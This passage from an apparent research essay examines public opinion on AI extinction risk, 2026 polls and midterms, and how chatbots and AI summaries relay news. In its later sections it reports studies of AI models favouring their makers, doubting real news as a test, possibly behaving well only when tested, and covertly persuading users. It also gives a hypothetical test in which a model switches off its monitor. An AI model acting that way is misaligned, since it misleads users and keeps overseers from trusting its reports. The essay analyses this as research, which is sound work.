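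In Entman's terms, the two sites differed over the problem, the culprit and the remedy. But two articles about different events can only illustrate how partisan news might widen the gap. They are too few to represent either site's coverage, let alone left-wing and right-wing news as a whole. Their readers may also have chosen these sites because of views they already held, so only an experiment could show that the articles changed anyone's mind.

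### Where the parties still agree

Other questions show much less division. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Its sample could have been too small to detect a modest gap. Both studies predate September 2026, so they cannot show whether agreement lasted through the autumn.

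Agreement on a vague question does not always mean equal worry. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In YouGov's other polls that year, fewer than half of Americans were concerned that it would. A political gap in worry could therefore develop even while both parties still agree that the danger exists.

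Support for more AI regulation has grown slightly in YouGov's polls, from 71% of Americans in March 2025 to 75% in April 2026. Agreement on specific laws is harder to measure. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, said three 2025 surveys showed "overwhelming bipartisan" opposition to blocking state AI laws. The result was less decisive in YouGov's April 2026 poll, where 40% opposed federal blocking, 31% favoured it and 30% were unsure.

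People who disagree about extinction can agree about policy, as the July focus groups did on all six measures that Engagious tested. A conservative who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still want rules to protect jobs or children.

Agreement on at least one policy probably lasted through September. A Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30 found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, about the same as in the CBS poll, then even if the remaining 14% of respondents were all Republicans, slightly more than half of Republicans (16 of the 30 points) supported the standards.

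## Why many who think extinction likely do not rank AI as a top issue

A voter who supports safety standards for AI may still care far more about the price of food. Agenda-setting concerns how people rank issues, as in the Chapel Hill study, so polls in which people choose between AI and other issues test it more directly than polls about how much AI worries them.

The American political magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these three.

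| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or no view | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 7% ranked AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27). Among everyone else, about 5% did (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but the true gap can't be much more than five points. Thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no bearing on how high a voter ranked AI. About two-thirds of those who ranked it highly must have had some other reason, such as jobs or data centres.

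The title's "don't care" goes too far, though. A voter whose third most important issue is AI would count among the 25%.

### What people name without a list

*The Argument* asked voters directly about extinction from AI, which may have suggested the idea to some of them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities avoided this problem in a British survey from 31 July to 2 August 2024 by asking 1,452 adults, recruited through Prolific, to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the sorting by hand. They weighted the results to match the British population by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote.

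About 9% named AI. Climate change was named most often (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). When Britons chose from YouGov's list in 2023, about 17% picked robots or AI.

Listing AI as an option probably raised its score more than these figures suggest. Most people in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each, so most causes should have scored higher without a list. Climate change did, rising from 38% to 58%, but AI's share fell by almost half. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. Timing could also have contributed, because YouGov ran its survey in the year of the extinction statement, a year before the unprompted survey.

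### How low AI ranks

Other American polls from 2026 support *The Argument*'s low figure. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts to choose the top priority for Congress. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. In July, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 1,793 adults which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss, without giving them a list.

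An October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found a much higher share. According to the figures in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), its respondents could name several issues as among the most important for their vote.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share choosing AI |
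|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | One issue from a list | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | One issue from a list | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Two issues from a list | 4% |
| Jain, May–June | Two issues | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue, no list | 2% (technology or AI) |
| AP-NORC, October | Several issues | 35% |

In the AP-NORC poll, many people considered AI important to their vote, but more said the same of the economy (85%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Campaigners who quote the 35% and sceptics who quote the 1% can both be accurate.

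Listing possible answers can also distort these rankings. Pew Research Center asked another 1,761 adults its July question with five named issues and an "other" option. Health care rose from 4% to 19%, and the economy from 27% to 47%. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in to appear in the results.

### Answers that cost nothing

Many of the 27% may not have meant their answer. Calling extinction likely on a survey doesn't commit respondents to acting on that belief, and some may use the answer to express dislike of AI companies. In *The Argument*'s poll, believing extinction likely was only weakly linked to ranking AI as a top issue. That fits this explanation, since a firm belief that AI will kill everyone should change at least some people's priorities.

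Naming a top issue takes no more effort than agreeing with an alarming statement. The main difference is that a person can agree with any number of alarming statements but can choose only one or two top issues.

Climate change is a useful comparison because so many Britons named it as a threat to humanity without a prompt, so they were not just agreeing with a pollster's suggestion. Yet only 6% of the American voters questioned by Echelon Insights put the environment and climate change in their top two issues. The surveys come from different countries and ask different things, but people evidently can sincerely see something as a threat to humanity and still rank other issues above it. Insincere answers therefore probably explain only part of the gap for AI.

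### A danger that seems distant or out of reach

Jain and colleagues at *The Argument* think the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Their poll offers some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. *Roe v. Wade* had protected abortion rights, and polls did not show how much its end would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it.

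People may also rank AI lower because they expect extinction to be decades away. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 2090 has good reason to give this year's rent a higher priority.

This explanation seems to conflict with Weaver and colleagues' finding on remote issues, which suggests that news coverage should be unusually effective at raising extinction among the public's priorities. Both can be true if remoteness makes people depend on the news but also makes the subject seem irrelevant to them, because in McCombs's account that sense of irrelevance weakens the influence of coverage.

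A feeling of powerlessness might matter more than distance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done. He thought they felt the world was "less and less in their control" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Data centres help to separate the two explanations. Few opponents knew of one near their home, so the problem was mostly outside their own experience too. But a county board can reject a data centre, whereas people cannot vote on superintelligence. An experiment could test whether powerlessness matters by telling half its participants about a law that would reduce the risk of extinction, then asking everyone to rank the issues.

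### Competition from prices, war and immigration

To put AI among their top two issues, people also have to leave out something else. In the Echelon Insights survey, the cost of living, political corruption, jobs and the economy, and the state of democracy together received 60% of all choices. Immigration received another 7%.

The British survey contains a small example of the same effect. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, although the party's manifesto did not raise the subject. They were also much less likely to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities suggests that this may have left room for AI among their answers.

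If AI ranks low because it competes with other issues, more people should pick it when they can choose more issues. More people did in the AP-NORC poll, where 35% picked it. Some of that increase may come from the different wording or from September's news, but it is so large that the number of choices probably accounts for much of it.

It is harder to tell whether AI ranks below other issues because they get more coverage or because they affect people more. In Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and people notice grocery prices without reading the news. The economy leads in most of the world too. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a 2025 Gallup survey of 107 countries in which the economy was the most common answer for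 the most important problem. The United States was one of nine countries where politics came first, so concern about AI there competes with anger at politicians as well as worry about prices.

### An issue without a party

Parties keep their favourite issues in the news by campaigning on them, and voters learn to associate each issue with one party. Neither party is associated with AI in this way. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. According to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown among both Republicans and Democrats, which gave neither party an obvious advantage.

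Politicians had little reason to campaign on AI. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. This expectation was accurate, but it may also have helped keep AI a low priority for voters, because candidates who think voters don't care about AI will give reporters little to write about.

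Still, a party's backing is not enough to make an issue a priority. Democrats have campaigned on climate change for decades, yet it ranks barely higher than AI. The lack of a party championing the issue may help keep AI off the agenda, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### Gallup's monthly question and the September warnings

The surge of extinction warnings in September 2026 was an opportunity to test for agenda-setting. The best available series is from Gallup (2026), which asks people by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup doesn't provide a list of answers, and people can give more than one. The July poll had 1,200 respondents.

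Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents named the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", in July, and 1% did in both August and September. The increase came before Coxon resigned, and because of rounding, a handful of people could have produced it. A rise to 3% or 4% in September would probably have been visible even in a sample of this size, although Gallup began that month's interviews a week before the resignation.

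Mentions of a new issue can rise several points within a month after a sudden event. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in February. With the United States involved in a war with Iran, 5% did in March and 8% in April, before the share fell to 3% by July. Mentions of AI did not rise this way in September. The comparison is imperfect because the war also affected people directly, and mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May.

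This is some evidence against the idea that dramatic coverage will quickly make AI a national priority. It is weaker evidence against agenda-setting theory, which is about how much coverage an issue gets relative to other issues. In September, extinction may have received far more coverage than usual but still far less than the war, prices and the election campaign. The theory's best-known successes also took longer than a few weeks. For example, concern about crime in Texas rose over about two and a half years.

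Search data would help check how long people's interest lasted, although people can search out of curiosity or doubt as easily as concern. Koyama and colleagues found an increase in Google searches, but it was for data centres and began well before the resignation.

### The November midterms

AI was already part of the campaign before September. On 28 August, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) described anger in Pennsylvania over data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress there, had released an advertisement comparing technology companies with earlier industries that "left us with their mess to clean up".

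In the last polls before the vote, AI ranked no higher than the middle of voters' priorities. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes reports that in the same October survey, 30% of registered voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. These are substantial figures, but respondents could call any number of issues extremely important.

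On election day, most voters were concerned chiefly with the economy or the state of democracy. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, reports that about four in ten considered the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten or so were split among all other issues. The Republican polling firm Cygnal later asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last with 1%. Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm, announced the result at a webinar that Mills covered.

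On the same day, however, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests by Mills's count, which differs slightly from Miklian's. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress, and that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

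These results are compatible. People who rank AI tenth can still vote against a data centre when the ballot question covers only that issue. When they choose a member of Congress, they have to weigh AI against their other concerns, and most care more about something else. AI can therefore have little influence on which candidates people choose while strongly influencing what they expect those candidates to do.

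Polls may also understate AI's role because voters can describe an AI-related concern as a different issue. A voter who turned against a candidate for welcoming a data centre that might raise electricity bills could tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. This would help reconcile Chow's account with Cygnal's 1%. It would not help explain the missing effect of September's warnings, because someone worried about extinction has no similarly familiar category to choose instead of AI.

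## How platforms, chatbots and AI summaries pass on the news

How often voters hear about AI, compared with prices or the war with Iran, depends partly on where they get their news. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that social and video networks (54%) had passed news sites and apps (51%) as a source of news. A social feed selects and ranks news alongside posts from people like Coxon, while a chatbot also rewrites the news it passes on.

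### Who gets news from chatbots

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that the share of people using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Much of the rise came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

The people most likely to use chatbots for news are the young (17% of the youngest age group, compared with 5% of the oldest) and those most interested in news (19% of the extremely interested, compared with 7% of the not very interested). This probably limits how much chatbots can change beliefs about AI risk for now, because keen followers of the news have probably heard the arguments already. At the Harvard talk on extinction, the people most likely to change their estimates were those who had heard little about the arguments.

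About 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. They most often use chatbots to ask follow-up questions about the news (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%), summarising it (34%) and checking whether a source is reliable (33%). In the UK and Canada, summarising is the most common use. People who ask follow-up questions have often read an article already, but those who ask for the latest news may see only the chatbot's version.

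In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so a little under half of chatbot users say they regularly open the original. People may overstate this, since checking sources sounds responsible.

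### Summaries in search results

Many people who never open a chatbot still read AI summaries, because Google puts them above its search results. In March 2025, Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

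Pew did not randomly assign summaries to searches, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google tends to show them for full questions, and someone who asks how tall a giraffe is may not want to read a web page anyway. Whatever the reason, the 1% figure means that almost nobody opened the sources a summary cited, so almost nobody could have noticed if it had misreported them.

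By 2026, Google had introduced these summaries in nearly all the markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, but it had turned them off for some news searches, particularly those about breaking stories. Those searches show a row of articles instead. Summaries still appear for background questions about the news. A search for Coxon's name on 9 September would therefore have been more likely to lead to journalists' own reports than a search for "is AI dangerous".

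### How a chatbot answers "Is AI dangerous?"

A chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training or search the web first. A model that relies on training has no information about later events and may not accept reports of them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave models real news articles to discuss. At least 23 answers from two of Anthropic's Claude models described an article about events after their training as a possible test. One raised the question of "whether I'll credulously accept fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". A model that reasons this way could treat a true report of a resignation as fake.

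If the chatbot searches, it turns the question into search terms, so "Why is AI so dangerous?" and "Is the AI panic overblown?" will bring up different articles. A toolkit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, lists oversensitivity to wording among the common faults of AI assistants. This fault includes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear.

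The chatbot then selects a few of the many pages it finds. Some newspapers put their articles behind paywalls or block AI software. Similar barriers blocked nearly three-quarters of the downloads that Allaham and colleagues attempted. A chatbot that cannot open a newspaper's investigation may rely instead on free websites, including the AI companies' own announcements.

Summaries leave out most of an article, and the first details to go are often those that would help a reader judge the risk, such as a probability or the conditions of a test. A detail's position in the article can also affect whether it is kept. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries of news interviews resembled the beginning of the interview more closely than the middle or end. The average difference was small, and only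 4% to 6% of summaries leaned heavily towards the beginning. But reporters often put the expert who disagrees near the end of an article, so even a slight tilt towards the beginning could remove the only objection.

The chatbot also has to credit its sources and choose a tone. The toolkit's list of faults includes links that do not exist, agency reports credited to the wrong outlet, and an overconfident tone. Attribution matters a great deal for AI risk because so much of the news consists of personal estimates. If a chatbot omits Hubinger's name from his estimate, it presents one researcher's opinion as fact. Reuters made a similar mistake without using a chatbot.

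### One article in two sentences

Suppose a newspaper publishes a long article in April about the invented safety test. In January, testers ran 1,000 trials designed to tempt a model to switch off the program monitoring it, and it did so in two. A newer version did so in none of another 1,000 trials. One professor calls the result worrying and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. Near the end of the article, another professor says that staged tests reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

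In September, a reader asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous. The chatbot finds the article and answers, "An AI model has switched off the program monitoring it during safety tests. Experts warn that AI could cause a catastrophe."

| In the article | In the summary |
|---|---|
| Two of 1,000 trials | "has switched off" |
| The testers designed the trials to tempt the model | Missing |
| The tests took place in January, and a newer version passed | Missing |
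| One professor's estimate of 5% this century | "Experts warn", "could" |
| Another professor's objection | Missing |

The summary is accurate, apart from turning one professor into "experts", but it is much more frightening than the article. A summary that selected different details would be reassuring: "An AI model almost never interfered with its monitoring in safety tests, and its maker has since fixed the problem. Experts disagree about whether such tests matter." But "fixed" goes beyond the evidence. If the newer version still switched off its monitor an average of twice per 1,000 trials, there would be about a 14% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no cases in 1,000 trials.

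Two sentences can include nearly all the important information: "In January, an AI model switched off its monitoring program in two of 1,000 trials designed to tempt it, and a newer version did so in none. One professor put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, while another said that staged tests reveal little about ordinary use." This version is more than twice as long as the frightening one but takes only about 20 seconds to read.

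Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot lets readers ask how many trials there were or whether anyone disagreed. It can also combine several articles, so it can include a professor's reply that came after the first reporter's deadline. But readers of the frightening version have little reason to ask about a second professor they have never heard of.

### How accurate the answers are

The largest audit of chatbots' news answers is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

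*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the participating broadcaster DW, reported that assistants "misrepresent news content in 45% of cases". That reading is harsh, because the 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing or misleading source. About 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems, so more than half of the faulty answers had no major accuracy problem.

Results also varied widely between products. An EBU (2025) press release reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the overall average of 45% means the other three averaged (4 × 45 − 76)/3, or about 35%.

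Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and their own journalists marked the chatbots' answers, so they were not neutral judges. The audit also did not mark human journalists by the same standard, though they too change details when they condense a story, as the coverage of Coxon's posts showed. The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study, but the results are not directly comparable. All four companies have released much stronger models since 2025, and the broadcasters do not appear to have repeated the audit, so its percentages are probably a poor estimate of how often chatbots make errors now.

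A more recent paper, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), tested web browsers with built-in assistants that summarise news. The summaries were mostly accurate, with far fewer problems than the broadcasters' audit found. But the browsers had a simpler task, because a browser that summarises an article already has the right source. The assistants in the audit had to find their own sources, and that was where they most often failed.

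### Changes in tone and slant

An accurate summary can still change a story's tone. Alessa and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 interviews from CNN and the American public radio network NPR. Another model labelled each interview and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary. For Amazon product reviews, the figure was about 15% for three of the models and 34.5% for the fourth, a small model called Phi-3-mini.

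The researchers call this a change of framing, but they measured only tone, which is much narrower than framing as Entman defines it. Our two invented summaries could both count as neutral in tone and still suggest opposite conclusions about whether anyone has AI under control.

Most of the shifts in the news interviews also cancelled out. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.2% of the interviews went from negative to neutral and 8.6% went from neutral to negative, so the total share of negative texts fell by less than three percentage points. Complete reversals were very rare. Some of the changes may also be labeling errors, since the model that assigned the labels could easily label two texts differently when both were on the border between neutral and negative.

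These models are now obsolete, but later tests also found that summaries tend to be milder than the originals. The browser summaries reduced both political bias and negative emotion. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models and found that their summaries drifted towards the political centre. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, expressed political views most strongly. However, a single automated evaluator scored all the summaries. The models themselves too often rated articles as centrist, and an evaluator with the same tendency would exaggerate the drift.

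The browser summaries sometimes added a slant. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The software may have recognised the outlet and imitated its style. Alternatively, a neutral article from a right-leaning outlet may already have been close to the line between neutral and right-leaning, so a small random change could push it over.

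The slant of summaries also varied by subject. On abortion, which voters associate with Democrats, 10% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 4% received right-leaning ones. Voters associated AI with neither party in mid-2026, so this pattern gives little reason to expect a consistent partisan slant in summaries about AI risk.

A shift towards calmer wording is more likely to matter. If an article reports a warning of extinction in alarming language, a neutral summary may make the danger seem smaller. Whether that leaves the reader better informed depends on how well the original wording matched the evidence. A moderate position is also hard to define, because the midpoint between "AI will probably kill everyone" and "the danger is imaginary" is still a strong claim about the risk.

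### One number for a disputed risk

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026 to commit to a probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
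|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Average estimate | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' median estimate is twice the researchers', but the researchers' average is higher because a minority of them gave very high estimates. The main difference is that the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Estimates from models released since March 2026 were even closer together than those from older models.

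A person who asks three chatbots the question will probably get similar answers and may take them for independent confirmation. Kauk thinks the answers are not independent, since the models probably learned from the same published surveys and articles. The models referred to experts, researchers, polls or forecasts in about 18% of their explanations. A chatbot can therefore leave out dissenting experts even when it isn't summarising an article.

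The models also agreed on the cause. When Kauk offered four possibilities, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI and almost none named malicious use. In Quinnipiac's September poll, by contrast, more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. The questions differ, because Kauk asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about the worst dangers of AI may hear about one they had not considered the most serious.

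The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive, so people who pay for a stronger model might get a somewhat higher figure. These estimates all came from one English prompt that required a number, and the models had no web access. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot whether AI is dangerous, it may search for recent news and give no probability.

### What rewritten news does to readers

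Experiments with AI-rewritten news have mostly tested whether people trust it, while experiments with ordinary headlines have tested what people believe after reading about AI risk. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal American channel MSNBC to appeal more to conservatives.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder synonyms. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The 176 conservatives who took part did not clearly trust the new versions more. Their average rating rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which is within the margin of error of 0.12.

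In the second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences, and it changed the same accusation to describe a policy "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time, 176 conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy. The 172 liberals also trusted them slightly more (0.16 points), so the rewriting did not alienate the outlet's usual audience.

The rewriting may have worked because it changed what the headlines claimed. "Viewed as" turns an assertion into a report of someone's opinion, which commits the writer to less and so is easier to accept. When a separate group of conservatives compared the original and rewritten headlines, they said the factual claims had changed in 38% of cases, though the rewriting instructions prohibited this. A chatbot could similarly turn "AI could kill us all" into "some researchers view AI as a serious risk". More conservatives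 might trust the second sentence, but it is a weaker warning, and they could trust it without becoming worried about AI.

Feroz and Kunst also used language models to simulate the human participants. In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives trusted the synonym versions significantly more, but the real conservatives did not. A company that tested its news summaries only on simulated readers could easily misjudge how real readers would respond.

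In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested chatbot persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

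The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the payment, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the users in the quiet group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But lack of exposure does not explain the whole gap, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034/0.6).

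A chatbot with a slant on AI risk would probably face the same obstacle, because few everyday conversations, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, lead naturally to the risk of extinction. But people who ask whether AI is dangerous raise the subject themselves, and a smaller test in the same study is closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version made opinions of social media more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A chatbot's slant can therefore have a modest and fairly lasting effect on people's opinions of a technology, at least when they discuss it directly.

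### AI products on the companies that make them

When Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, people could ask those companies' own chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, whether to believe the accusation. Newspapers also report on their owners, but those owners are rarely the subject of so much of the news, and a chatbot's user cannot see who made each editorial decision.

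Finke and Casper tested whether AI models' answers about negative news are more favourable to the companies that made them. They registered their methods in advance, collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, and had 21 models from those companies discuss the stories in response to 25 kinds of prompt. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

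Comparing these scores directly would be misleading, because some companies' scandals are worse than others' and some models are more lenient toward every company. Suppose xAI's models average 60 points out of 100 on stories about xAI and 50 on stories about its rivals, while the rivals' models average 45 and 50 on the same two sets of stories. xAI's models are then 10 points more favorable to xAI than to its rivals, and the rivals' models are 5 points less favorable to it. The difference of 15 points is a fair measure of partiality, and is close to the real result for xAI.

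| Company | Partiality of its models, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| xAI | +14.8 |
| DeepSeek | +8.2 |
| Anthropic | +4.7 |
| OpenAI | +3.6 |
| Alibaba | +0.4 |
| Meta | −0.3 |
| Google | −1.1 |

The first four results are far too large to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no partiality. The newest xAI model gave its most extreme answer when a user asked how to respond to a report that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The model replied "No changes needed" and praised xAI's transparency. Most answers were much less blatant, and a user who read only one could not detect a bias of four or five points.

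At all four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. The companies may have reduced the bias, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Finke and Casper could not tell whether any company had intended the bias. A model could also pick it up from a company's internal documents or develop it without anyone intending it.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with subtler questions. The researchers asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, changing only the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected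 the estimate. The researchers developed many of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

Another of their tests is closer to news summarising. A user deciding whether to leave one company for another asked for research on how much it matters to have an interesting job. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Part of the difference came from which papers Claude Fable 5 mentioned. If a chatbot selected news articles in the same way, its summary could favour its maker even if every sentence were true.

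Models may also favour AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), 11 models gave advice on investments, studies, careers and business ideas. AI appeared in 75% of their lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. Those recommendations could be good advice, but the models also overestimated how much more AI jobs pay. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by 10%, while the real difference between matched jobs was less than 3%.

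The effect of this on answers about AI risk is unclear. A model that favours AI might understate the danger, but high expectations of AI can also make it seem more dangerous. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, some Claude models gave a higher chance that the current approach would lead to human-level AI when a critical post tagged Anthropic. A higher estimate flatters the company's technology, but it could also alarm someone who fears such a system. In Kauk's study, the models' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was twice the researchers'.

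Social platforms can have the same conflict of interest. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Musk that Grok reads every post on X to recommend content. Grok may therefore have influenced who saw Coxon's thread about Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Grok's maker. Finke and Casper did not test how Grok ranks posts about rival companies.

Telling people about a chatbot's motives may help them resist its attempts to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared participants who read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views with participants who read no warning. In one experiment, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. The warnings gave some protection. News services that use AI could similarly print a line above each summary that names the company whose model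 wrote it and states whether the story concerns that company.

None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's answer or summary changes what people believe about AI risk. An experiment could test this by giving each person a news article about a safety test, a summary by the model's maker or a summary by a rival, then asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much it worries them. If the effect were as large as the one Velez and colleagues found for social media, about 560 people in each of the three groups would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers would also need to question people again some weeks later and let them click through to the original article.
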